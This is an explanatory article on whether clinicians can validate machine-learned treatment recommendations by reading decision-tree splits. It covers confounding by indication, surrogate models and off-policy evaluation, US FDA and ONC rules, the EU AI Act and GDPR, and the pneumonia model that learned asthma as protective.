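# Explainability in machine-learned treatment recommendations, and whether clinicians can validate them by reading the model's splits

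## Learned treatment rules and what it means to explain one

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or recommendations to use in making a decision about a particular patient. Programmers write some of this software from published guidelines. Other systems learn from the records of past patients. An algorithm searches the records for patterns linking patients' characteristics, treatments and outcomes, then uses those patterns to give advice about new patients. Regulators, developers and clinicians often ask that this advice be explainable. A common approach is to express it as a small decision tree, or to rank the variables that most influence it, so that clinicians can compare it with their own practice and with established medical knowledge. How much that comparison can show depends partly on the kind of advice the software gives.

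### Predicting a risk and recommending a treatment

Much of the machine-learned software in medicine predicts outcomes, such as how likely a patient is to die within a month of an operation. A surgeon can use that estimate to warn the family or book an intensive-care bed, but it does not settle whether to operate. Bokenkamp, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Improve the Appropriate Use and Decrease the Misuse*, describe moving from prediction to recommendation. Their group first built decision trees that estimate surgical risk, which surgeons now use through smartphone applications, and then a tree that recommends when to inflate a balloon inside the aorta of a bleeding trauma patient. The later tree chooses treatment to improve the outcome rather than only estimating its likelihood. Stoumpou, Tysarowski and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable AI Tool for SAVR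 vs TAVR*, found a similar gap in heart surgery, where most existing models estimate the risk of one or the other method of replacing a valve but do not recommend which a given patient should have.

Anyone can check a prediction of death by waiting to see whether the patient dies. A treatment recommendation is harder to check because it depends on comparing what happens to a patient under one treatment with what would have happened to the same patient under another. The example here uses four invented patients with the same illness, which doctors treat with either a drug or an operation. In this illness, low systolic blood pressure (the upper figure in a blood-pressure reading) is a bad sign.

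| Patient | Age | Systolic pressure (mmHg) | Treatment received | Outcome with the drug | Outcome with the operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 44 | 125 | Drug | Survives | (Survives) |
| Ben | 59 | 118 | Drug | Survives | (Survives) |
| Carla | 67 | 78 | Operation | (Dies) | Survives |
| Dev | 84 | 74 | Operation | (Survives) | Dies |

The entries in parentheses are counterfactual outcomes, meaning what would have happened under the treatment the patient did not receive. In a real hospital's records, those four cells are blank, as is the corresponding cell for every additional patient, so developers have to estimate the missing outcomes. *Towards Optimal Valve Prescription for Transcatheter Aortic Valve Replacement (TAVR) Surgery* (Paschalidis, Stoumpou and colleagues, 2025) describes a common method, which starts by training one model on the patients who received one treatment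 and another on the patients who received the alternative, and then applies both models to every patient.

Suppose a risk model, trained on thousands of similar patients, correctly flags Carla and Dev as being in danger. Ana and Ben live with either treatment, but Carla needs the operation, and Dev, who is too frail for it, needs the drug. The difference between Carla and Dev is in the parentheses, and a correct prediction of risk does not provide it.

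The records also misleadingly favour the drug, because both patients who took it lived and one of the two who had the operation died. The full table shows that the treatments do equally well overall: three of the four patients would survive if everyone took the drug, and three of the four would survive if everyone had the operation. The drug looks better in the records because the doctors operated on the two sickest patients. This bias is called confounding by indication, and it arises when clinicians choose treatments for reasons that also affect the outcome. Similarly, fires that draw six engines do more damage than fires that draw one, because dispatchers send more engines to bigger fires. A program that learned only from engine counts and repair bills would recommend sending fewer engines.

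In medicine, this makes a model trained on a sicker group, as Paschalidis and colleagues put it, overly pessimistic about the treatment that group received. The usual remedy is to estimate each patient's chance of receiving each treatment from the recorded characteristics, and to give more weight to patients who received an unlikely one. This corrects only for reasons that are in the record. If the surgeon operated on Carla partly because she looked grey and clammy, and nobody wrote that down, the weighting cannot account for it. A randomised trial avoids the problem by assigning treatments at random, but developers of learned treatment rules often have only ordinary hospital records.

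### Reading a policy tree

A treatment policy is a rule that assigns a treatment to every patient according to recorded characteristics. "Give everyone the drug" is a treatment policy. A better one for the four patients above would be:

- Is systolic blood pressure below 90 mmHg?
  - No: give the drug (Ana, Ben).
  - Yes: is the patient 80 or older?
    - No: operate (Carla).
    - Yes: give the drug (Dev).

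Each yes/no question is a split. Each end point is a leaf, which holds all the patients who gave the same answers on the way down. A tree that recommends a treatment at every leaf is a policy tree. All four patients survive under this one, whereas Dev died under the doctors' choices in the table. A fitting algorithm chooses the questions, cut-offs and treatments to make the average estimated outcome over past patients as good as it can.

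*Learning Optimal Prescriptive Trees from Observational Data* (2021) calls for highly interpretable policies in settings like this so that policy-makers, and the people the system acts on, can "audit and scrutinize" the decision process. A tree with three leaves is attractive for this purpose because the whole policy fits on an index card.

The index card leaves out the comparison behind its recommendation. To conclude that the operation suits patients like Carla, someone has to compare operated and unoperated patients within her leaf, and the comparison is fair only if doctors' choice of whom to operate on was unrelated to how well those patients would have done anyway. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Optimal Decision Trees using Dynamic Programming* (2023) reviews earlier methods that assume either randomised data or leaves within which the past choice of treatment did not depend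 on the patient. Two of these methods can return trees that violate the assumption, and a clinician cannot tell whether it holds by reading a split such as "systolic pressure below 90".

More recent methods first estimate the counterfactual outcomes with separate models, then fit the tree to those estimates. Panossian, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Using Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Algorithms in the Management of Blunt Splenic Trauma*, recommend their policy trees because, they argue, a binary split clearly documents every decision on the way to a treatment. This is true of the finished tree, but they fitted it to estimates from random forests, which average the outputs of many trees and which no clinician can read in the same way. The clinician can therefore see exactly what the policy is, but much less of why the algorithm produced it.

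When a model has too many parts to draw, developers often report variable importance instead, which is a score for how much the model's output depends on one input variable. A clinician who sees a high score for blood pressure can conclude that the recommendation depends heavily on it, but usually can't tell from the score which treatment the model recommends when blood pressure is low.

### Readable models and explanations after the fact

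An interpretable model is one whose whole decision rule a person can read, such as the three-leaf tree above. A post hoc explanation is an account produced afterwards for a model that nobody can read directly. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a review, makes much the same distinction, treating interpretability as a property of the model itself and explainability as a set of methods for clarifying models that lack it. Interpretability depends on a model's size as well as its type. The review notes that one can trace the exact path any patient took through a tree, but that this gets harder as the tree gets deeper.

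*Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (Matsson, Litman and Johansson, 2025) gives an example of the problem with a treatment policy that can't be explained. In 2017, researchers used a neural network to learn a treatment policy for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For severely ill patients, the policy recommended lower doses of vasopressors, the drugs that raise blood pressure, than clinicians were giving. The policy might have picked up a real pattern of overtreatment or learned from confounded records, but the network provided no readable rationale that could show which.

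One response is to fit a surrogate model, a simpler model trained to imitate the complex one, and to read that instead. *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in HFpEF*, an analysis of trials in a form of heart failure, takes this approach. Its main model combines dozens of coefficients to estimate how much each patient would gain from a drug. Because nobody can turn those coefficients into a bedside rule, the investigators trained a tree of at most eight leaves to reproduce the main model's estimates, with cut-offs in ordinary laboratory units. They present the tree as an approximation of the model, not a replacement for it. *Dense random survival forests identify interpretable patient profiles with heterogeneous treatment benefit* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does something similar. Its forest measures how alike two cancer patients are by the share of trees in which they land in the same leaf.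 A clustering step sorts patients into groups on that measure, and a single, readable decision tree then summarises the groups already formed.

Two easily confused standards apply to these explanations. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes, and plausibility is how well it agrees with what clinicians already believe. A small policy tree that the software actually runs is faithful because the explanation is the model itself. A surrogate or an importance ranking is faithful to some degree, which has to be measured. Faithfulness does not determine plausibility in either case, because plausibility depends on the reader's beliefs.

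Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, offer a fourteen-item checklist for people who evaluate explanations in clinical software. Under "coherence", clinicians rate on a four-point scale how well an explanation fits background knowledge and established consensus. Separate items cover whether the explanation is correct, which calls for comparison with a known ground truth where one exists, and whether it captures causes. They warn that post hoc methods do not reliably reveal how an opaque model works, and that different methods may give conflicting explanations of the same model. They also report that explanations which match clinicians' reasoning raise trust. Together, these observations are a little worrying, because trust could rise with plausibility even where the explanation misdescribes the model.

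### Four questions

When somebody calls a treatment recommendation explainable, there are four things a clinician might want to know about it:

1. Can the clinician understand the rule?
2. Is it the rule the software uses?
3. Does it agree with clinical knowledge?
4. Do patients do better when clinicians follow it?

Some hypothetical cases show that a firm grasp of one of these does not take a person most of the way to the next.

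Suppose a hospital's software is a neural network, and the vendor hands out a card printed with the three-leaf tree from above. The surgeons understand the card perfectly, and it matches the network's output for 95% of patients. The other 5% have kidney failure, and the network recommends the drug for them whatever their age or blood pressure. For these patients, the card gives surgeons a clear but incorrect explanation of what the software did. The heart-failure surrogate raises the same issue in practice, and addressing it requires measuring how often the small tree and the full model agree, and for which patients they differ.

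Suppose the software actually runs a decision tree with one split, which gives the drug to patients who arrive at a weekend and the operation to everyone else. This rule is easy to understand, and it is exactly the rule in use. An algorithm might learn it if the weekend surgical team was small and operated only on desperate cases, so that weekend operations had a high death rate in the records. Reading the tree is very useful here, because a clinician can see that the rule makes no medical sense.

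In another version of the example, the software recommends operating within the hour on anyone whose blood pressure falls below 90. Every surgeon in the department agrees, since those patients have the least time to lose. A randomised trial then finds that more of them die than when the team spends the hour on fluids and warming. The surgeons understood the rule the software actually used and agreed with it because it fitted what they believed, but what they believed was wrong. A rule that seems perverse to clinicians may also turn out to help, so their disagreement is a reason to investigate further but does not prove an error.

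Evidence on whether patients do better is what clinical validation means here. It is evidence that a recommendation is correct for the patients it is meant for, and in its strongest form evidence that following it improves their outcomes. A trial can provide that. Short of a trial, developers turn to off-policy evaluation, which estimates from past records how patients would have fared under a policy that nobody followed. In the version that Matsson and colleagues describe, each past patient counts in proportion to

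probability of the treatment under the new policy ÷ probability of the treatment under past practice.

If doctors operated on one in ten patients of some type and the new policy always operates on them, the estimate counts each operated patient ten times and ignores the rest. It then depends on a few people, and becomes very unstable when the new policy differs greatly from past practice. It also requires that the records contain every reason that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, an assumption that confounding by indication may violate.

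Being able to read a policy does not make such an estimate more reliable. *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock* reports a policy tree with three splits for patients whose blood pressure has collapsed during sepsis. The tree divides patients first by their highest dose of pressure-raising drugs in the preceding six hours, and then by age or blood pressure. When the analysts scored the tree on the same patients they had learned it from, estimated mortality was 27.87%, against 47.31% for what clinicians had actually done. When they fitted the policy on part of the data and scored it on the remaining patients, the estimate rose to 37.89%, a ten-point difference that a clinician could not detect by reading the splits. Estimated mortality was 37.01% when every patient received one fixed strategy, so on the fairer estimate, tailoring treatment with the tree showed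 no benefit.

Das, Sil and Sarkar (2026), in *Proof-Grounded Patient-Specific Clinical Explanations from Knowledge-Graph Reasoning*, built an engine that lets a reader follow the path from a diagnostic system's output through explicit rules to a recommendation. Two of them checked the rules against clinical guidelines and corrected them. Das, Sil and Sarkar still conclude that clinical correctness and utility "require separate evaluation".

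### The claim that inspection permits validation

*An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) makes one of the best cases for inspectable treatment models. It uses reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning that looks for the sequence of actions with the best long-run result, to derive recommendations for intensive-care patients with low blood pressure. It then reduces the result to a short list of clinical situations that a doctor can go through one at a time. Its stated core contribution is that "the policies can be inspected and validated", and it does not claim that the recommendations are correct.

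The argument for inspection begins with the recognisable ways in which learned policies fail. Zhang and colleagues mention excessive optimism about treatments that clinicians have rarely tried, and the lumping together of conditions that a doctor would keep apart. Statistical checks on old records catch only some of these failures. Clinicians know things the records lack, about physiology, earlier trials, and how the numbers came to be in the chart. They cannot apply that knowledge to an opaque policy, and Matsson and colleagues agree that opacity can keep experts from spotting errors and artefacts. The argument concludes that if the policy is short, and the clinician reads the policy itself rather than an imitation of it, she can examine every recommendation, reject those that make no sense, and send the rest for further study before the software advises on a single patient. Zhang and colleagues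 found that their own policies scored better than current practice in off-policy evaluation. They take these scores as a reason to begin a thorough human review, and add that promising values guarantee neither that a strategy works nor that it is safe.

Developers of policy trees make a similar argument. Bokenkamp and colleagues hold that a transparent path lets clinicians understand exactly how each factor contributes to the decision. They examined their best tree for "clinical integrity and logic" before accepting it, and say it is not ready for bedside use. Stoumpou and colleagues cite their tree's agreement with earlier clinical findings as support for it, and name prospective validation as a next step.

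"Validating" a rule by inspection can mean two things. The weaker meaning is that inspection weeds out bad rules, and the weekend example suggests that it sometimes will. The stronger meaning is that passing inspection counts in a rule's favor. If experienced clinicians have reviewed every leaf and found it sensible, that is some evidence that patients would do well under the rule. How much evidence depends on how much the clinicians already know about which treatment is better for the patients in each leaf. Where good trials exist, they may know a lot, but then the software has less to add. Zhang and colleagues deliberately look for situations in which doctors treat similar patients differently, since advice would be most useful there. But medical opinion is already divided in those situations, so a reviewer's sense that a recommendation looks reasonable is the weakest evidence there.

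## What the law asks a clinician to be able to review

In the United States, a clinician's ability to review the basis of a recommendation helps determine whether the software is legally a medical device. If it is not, the developer can sell it without first showing the device regulator that it works. The European Union has no such exemption, and its duties to explain software come from the AI Act, the medical device rules and data-protection law. None of these texts mentions policy trees, but a developer might hope to satisfy them by showing the whole tree on screen. One can work out roughly how far that would meet the requirements of each.

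### The American exemption

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software that helps to diagnose or treat disease can be one. In December 2016 Congress took some clinical decision support out of the definition by adding section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, sets out four criteria, and software has to meet all of them:

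1. The developer does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that measures the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind such as studies and guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
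4. It enables that professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that the developer does not intend her to rely primarily on them in diagnosing or treating an individual patient.

Whether software qualifies depends on what its developer intends it to do. A product can qualify even if clinicians never review the basis of its advice, as long as the developer intended the product to let them do so. Software that advises patients does not qualify. The health secretary can also make a product subject to device law again after finding that it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

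A policy tree can fail these criteria because of its inputs, even if it is readable. FDA treats repeated measurements as a pattern, such as hourly heart-rate and oxygen readings that software analyses to spot patients who are getting worse. Routine vital signs from separate clinical encounters generally do not count as a pattern. A tree that splits on a single blood pressure reading at admission might therefore meet the criteria, but the same tree probably would not if it ran on the feed from an intensive-care monitor.

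Well-understood and accepted sources must also support the relevance of the medical information. FDA gives the example of heart-risk software that fails this requirement because it uses genetic variants with no established relevance to its recommendation. This matters for learned rules because an algorithm may choose a variable based on a link in the records that nobody had established. A tree therefore qualifies for the exemption more easily if its splits already look familiar.

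### What independent review requires

FDA first published a final interpretation of the criteria in 2022, and parts of the industry disliked it. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics including the chairman of the Senate health committee argued that some of its conditions had no basis in the statute. The CDS Coalition petitioned FDA in February 2023 to rescind it. FDA refused in January 2025 but later loosened some of the positions it had defended, as the National Law Review points out. It released the new version on 6 January 2026 without public comment. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls this unusual for changes that were more than minor. FDA reissued the guidance on 29 January to remove some leftover references to urgent decisions. A later discussion paper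 on generative AI, described in Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), sets no new requirements and leaves this guidance in place.

Readers can compare the two versions line by line using *FDA Guidance Clinical Decision Support Software*, the consultancy Innolitics' copy of the 2022 text.

| Subject | 2022 guidance | January 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
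| Use and patients | State the purpose, the intended user and the patient population | Same |
| Inputs | List them, with their relevance, how to obtain them and the data quality needed | Same |
| Algorithm | Summarise "the logic or methods" in plain language | Summarise "the general approach", in detail suited to the user, which could include the logic or methods |
| Data and validation | Describe the data, and the results of clinical studies that tested the algorithm | Same |
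| The individual patient | Show relevant facts about the patient, and flag missing or unexpected values | Same |
| Presentation | Give background on inputs, logic or methods, datasets and validation | Give background on underlying sources, put what matters most to the decision first, and avoid information overload |
| A single recommendation | Outside the exemption | Outside it, but FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate |
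| Urgent decisions | Fail both the recommendation and the independent-review criteria | Count only against independent review |

These are recommendations, and a developer may find another way to make independent review possible. FDA kept most of the list in the 2026 revision. The most relevant change for a policy tree is in the summary of the algorithm, where FDA replaced "logic" with the vaguer "general approach". The 2022 wording was not much stricter in practice, though. In both versions FDA gives the same examples of what a summary might mention, including "statistical modeling" and "AI/ML techniques", and does not ask for the decision rule itself. The 2026 text is somewhat stricter in another respect, because FDA added that the description should be sufficient for the intended user to understand the basis of the recommendation. In both versions FDA notes that it helps a clinician to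 see clearly how the software applied its logic to the patient.

The model therefore does not have to be interpretable. In the transcript of FDA's public briefing in March, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said in response to a question that software built on a large language model may meet the criterion if it sufficiently enables a clinician to review the basis of its recommendations. Large language models are the systems behind chatbots, and nobody can read their workings as a list of rules.

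Nor is a readable rule enough, and one of FDA's worked examples shows why. The software in it suggests follow-up options after a patient's annual mammogram, using the medical record and the findings in the mammography report. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The labelling states the purpose, the users and the patients, and nobody is in a hurry. FDA still classes it as a device, for three reasons:

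- Clinicians cannot tell what information the software takes from the record or the report.
- They have no details on whether the development and validation data were independent, or on how the cases were spread across sites, ethnic groups and levels of breast density, so they cannot judge whether the results generalise.
- They cannot see which key variables influenced the recommendation.

If the developers replaced this model with a small tree and printed it beside every recommendation, that would fully resolve the complaint about key variables. It would also resolve much of the complaint about inputs, although a split such as "systolic pressure below 90" does not tell a clinician whether to use the reading from before or after the patient received fluids. But the printed tree would not address the complaint about the data. With the earlier sepsis tree, for example, clinicians would have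 needed a description of the validation to learn of its weaker results on new patients.

Two more of FDA's examples suggest that the "basis" of a recommendation includes the evidence behind it. Software that ranks chemotherapy drugs can qualify if it gives clinicians the full reports of the studies it relies on and summarises each study's strength, such as its size and whether it was randomised. Similar software for depression is a device because it does not provide the full reports or identify the studies that best match the patient. By analogy, the basis for a leaf's recommendation to operate would include the comparison between operated and unoperated patients that led the algorithm to choose the operation. FDA does not say this explicitly about treatment policies learned from hospital records, and a developer could argue that clinicians need less information.

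### Single answers and urgent decisions

Every leaf of a policy tree names one treatment, and FDA's 2022 guidance excluded software that gives a single output from the exemption from the device rules. FDA was concerned about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough independent checking. It thought a clinician would be more likely to accept one answer as correct than to look for other information, and it preferred software that offered a list. The 2026 guidance keeps the definition of automation bias but drops the passage linking it to single answers. A specific treatment output still formally falls outside the exemption, but FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria.

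It is unclear how this applies to a policy tree. Such trees are most useful where medical opinion is divided, and there it would be odd to claim that only one option is appropriate. FDA's examples allow more than its wording suggests. One is software that sorts patients with chronic low back pain into a single recommended pathway, such as conservative management or referral to a spine surgeon, for a clinician to review. A policy tree could do this. FDA also accepts prioritised lists, so a cautious developer could have each leaf print a ranked list, with the operation first and the drug second, without changing what the algorithm learned from the records.

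FDA holds that a clinician facing a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation, so software for such decisions fails the independent-review criterion. Software that alerts staff to sepsis or stroke is therefore a device. The back-pain software also becomes one if the patients have acute pain from trauma and may need immediate treatment. The guidance sets no limit in minutes or hours. At the March briefing, FDA officials said that software predicting a cardiovascular event within 24 hours fails for lack of time, but that some other predictions of harm within 24 hours might not. They added that use in acute or intensive care does not by itself determine whether software fails.

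The tree that Bokenkamp and colleagues built for bleeding trauma patients would very probably fail on this ground, although a surgeon could read it in seconds. A trauma department could review every leaf in advance, as Zhang and colleagues propose, but FDA's guidance gives no explicit credit for this. FDA considers the time available when the clinician makes the decision. That is partly reasonable, since an advance review cannot reveal that a particular patient has a faulty blood-pressure reading or a condition that the tree does not account for. But an advance review is when a clinician could most usefully ask whether the rule itself is any good, and the criterion does not particularly encourage one.

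### Federal model cards and their removal

A second set of American rules required disclosure whether or not the software was a device. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic health record systems. Certification matters commercially because providers need certified systems to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments (National Law Review, *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, 2026).

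In late 2023 ONC finalised the HTI-1 rule, which required developers of certified systems to disclose 31 standard "source attributes" describing how each predictive tool was built, validated and maintained. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes this as the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified records. People called the disclosure a model card, and the California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared it to a nutrition label in a letter about the plan to abolish it.

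The comparison to a nutrition label fits a policy tree. A label lists facts about food that a shopper could not learn by looking at it, and the source attributes did the same for a model. Printing the tree would not have satisfied the rule, because the splits do not show who validated the model, on which patients, or when it was last updated. The rule also set no minimum level of performance, so a developer could comply by disclosing poor results.

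In December 2025, ONC proposed to "fully remove" the model-card requirements, along with 34 of its 60 certification criteria. The final rule, HTI-5, published on 28 October 2026, removes only 14 criteria but still removes the model-card requirements. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that the rule removes every source-attribute requirement, both for tools that apply published evidence and for predictive ones, as well as the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, except for some provisions that take effect on 1 January 2027. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) adds that the rule also removes annual review requirements, and that the government expects the rule as a whole to save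 more than $1.5 billion in regulatory costs.

Developers may still owe hospitals information under their contracts, and the National Law Review advises developers to check their duties under FDA rules and nondiscrimination law. But for software outside device regulation, a clinician who wants to know where a decision tree came from now depends much more on FDA's non-binding recommendations and on what her hospital negotiated.

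### The EU AI Act

The AI Act covers most treatment software through the medical device rules. Article 6 makes an AI system high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs assessment by an outside body. The EU's Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs treatment decisions in class IIa or above, and devices in those classes normally need assessment by a notified body, an organisation that national authorities designate for the task. A policy tree in clinical use would therefore usually be high-risk, even if it is easy to read, assuming that a tree learned from data counts as an AI system, as it probably does.

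Article 13 requires these high-risk devices to be transparent enough for deployers, usually hospitals, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The developer must supply instructions that give the intended purpose, the level of accuracy, the known circumstances that could create risks and, where appropriate, the system's performance for particular groups of people and the specifications for its input data. Where applicable, the instructions must also describe what the system can provide to explain its output. A printed tree would explain the output very well, but it would not include the accuracy figures or show whether the rule performs badly for patients with kidney failure.

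Article 14 requires human oversight of the same systems. The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it. Unlike FDA's exemption, these duties do not depend on how much time the clinician has. A tree helps with interpretation and may make it easier to notice when a recommendation does not fit the patient. But a junior doctor who can read every split does not have the power of oversight that Article 14 describes if her hospital penalises her for departing from the tree's recommendations.

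Article 86 sounds most like a right to explanation. It entitles a person to clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only to systems in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses. The medical entries include software that triages emergency patients and software that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for health care. Software that recommends a drug or an operation is normally high-risk because it is a device, and a patient whose doctor follows it has no right under Article 86 unless the software also has a listed use. Where the article does apply, showing the patient her path through the tree would explain a good deal of the decision, but the hospital would still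 have to explain how the tree's output was used.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported that month. It postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed revising the device regulations so that most of the high-risk requirements would not apply to devices directly.

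### The patient's right to information

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, already gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025 in case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check, and she wanted to know how the check had worked.

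The court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula or algorithm nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then balances the two sides' interests.

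A policy tree comes closer to satisfying this text than any other text here. Under the invented three-leaf tree, a hospital could tell Dev, who is 84 and has a systolic pressure of 74, that the software recommended the drug because his pressure was below 90 and he was over 80, and that it would have recommended the operation if he had been 79. This explanation is short, Dev can follow it, and it shows what would have changed the recommendation. The words "actually applied" also in effect require the explanation to be faithful to the software that made the recommendation. If the tree were only a surrogate for the hospital's real software, the same explanation might be false for Dev.

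But the right applies chiefly to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A decision normally falls outside that definition if a doctor weighs the recommendation and then decides for herself. In an earlier credit case, C-634/21, the court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another party draws strongly on it. A patient might argue by analogy that a recommendation doctors nearly always follow is also an automated decision, but that case was not about medicine.

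Even where the right applies, it covers how the software reached its recommendation and not whether patients do better under it.

### Disclosure and proof of benefit

Regulators assess whether a product works under device law, but even device law does not always require a trial of patients' outcomes. In the United States, manufacturers of the highest-risk devices need premarket approval and must provide reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. Many other devices reach the market through clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, often without a new clinical trial. For software inside the exemption, FDA recommends that developers describe the results of the clinical studies they conducted to validate the algorithm, so that clinicians can judge its likely performance and limits. It does not specify what those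 studies have to show. If a developer reported that the only validation was an off-policy estimate from old records, the disclosure would be useful but would prove very little about whether the software works.

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy. This requirement is fairly clear for a model that predicts death, but a treatment policy has no list of correct answers to be scored against, because the counterfactual outcomes are unknown. A developer could report how often the tree agrees with doctors' past choices, but that measure would penalise any tree that improved on those choices.

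The Medical Device Regulation comes closest to requiring proof of benefit. Manufacturers must show through a clinical evaluation that the device performs as intended and that its benefits outweigh its risks. The regulation defines clinical benefit as a positive impact on a person's health, in measurable outcomes relevant to patients, or a positive impact on patient management or public health. Because patient management counts, software that changes how doctors work may qualify without a demonstrated effect on survival.

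The evidence required also increases with the harm the software could cause. Software whose advice could lead to death or irreversible harm belongs in class III, which would probably include a tree that chose between a drug and an operation for Carla and Dev. With some exceptions, manufacturers of class III devices have to run a clinical investigation, which is a study in human subjects and need not be randomised. For lower classes they can often rely on published literature or existing data. Printing the tree would show the notified body exactly which rule it was assessing, but the manufacturer would still need clinical evidence for the recommendation at each leaf.

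## Clinicians reading prediction rules: the pneumonia model and the 126 intensive-care rules

FDA's independent-review criterion and the AI Act's oversight duties are both based on the assumption that clinicians are more likely to notice wrong advice when they can see the basis for it. The best evidence for this comes from models that predict risk of death, rather than from trees that recommend treatments. In two projects, people who read a model's rules found serious faults that the usual accuracy tests had missed.

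### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, Gregory Cooper and colleagues worked on a large American project to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. Hospitals could then admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which is cheaper and, for people who don't need hospital care, safer. The most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset, they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, an older method that adds up a weight for each of the patient's characteristics. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

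The project also tried a less accurate method that produced readable if-then rules, described in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995). One night it learned the rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a later talk, the modellers took the rule to the doctors at the next project meeting. The doctors regarded asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, but after some thought they said the pattern was probably real, because most patients with asthma would have gone straight into hospital.

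Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that pneumonia patients with asthma usually went directly to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Caruana (2017) adds in *Transparent ML* that people with asthma also tend to seek help sooner. This is another case of confounding by indication. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have taken away the care that made these patients look low-risk.

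The team decided against using the neural networks on patients. They could have fixed the asthma problem, for instance by retraining without that variable, but they worried that the networks had probably learned similar patterns that nobody could see. Pregnant women, for example, might also receive aggressive treatment, and a network might learn to treat pregnancy as protective. The team used logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but anyone could find the weight on asthma and change it.

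### Why the accuracy tests missed it

Developers normally test a model on patients held back from training. In their later analysis of 14,199 patients from the project, Caruana and colleagues trained on 9,847 and tested on the other 4,352. Asthmatic patients in both groups had received the same prompt care and survived because of it. A model that gave those in the test group a low risk was therefore correct, and would have scored better than one that gave them a high risk.

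*Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) reports that removing the asthma term from a pneumonia model reduced its accuracy by 0.0004. The edit affected 28 patients in the group examined, and the model misclassified two of them whom it had previously classified correctly. The accuracy test therefore slightly favours the unedited model, even though it is more dangerous.

The test measures how well a model predicts deaths under the care that patients actually received, but a doctor deciding whether to send someone home needs to know the counterfactual outcome, meaning what would happen without that care. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says that the unrepaired model is correct for a health insurer that wants to forecast deaths under ordinary care, but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. Testing on more patients would not have helped,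 nor would testing on patients from another hospital that also sent people with asthma to intensive care.

### Reading every term

Caruana and colleagues returned to the pneumonia data with a generalised additive model, which has the form

log odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(heart rate) + …

Each f is a curve that shows how much one variable adds to or subtracts from the risk, and a person can plot and read each curve separately. The pneumonia model also includes ten terms for pairs of variables, drawn as heat maps, making 56 terms in all. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.846 for random forests and 0.843 for logistic regression, so on this dataset making the model readable did not reduce its accuracy.

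The new model had also learned the asthma pattern, and it had learned that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lower the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, since such patients may get earlier and more aggressive care, but they say this needs further investigation. According to the AAAS abstract, "You don't need a background in medicine to question this rule". That is true of the asthma rule, but nobody in the original project recognised the two subtler patterns, which may have the same fault, and they went unremarked for about two decades.

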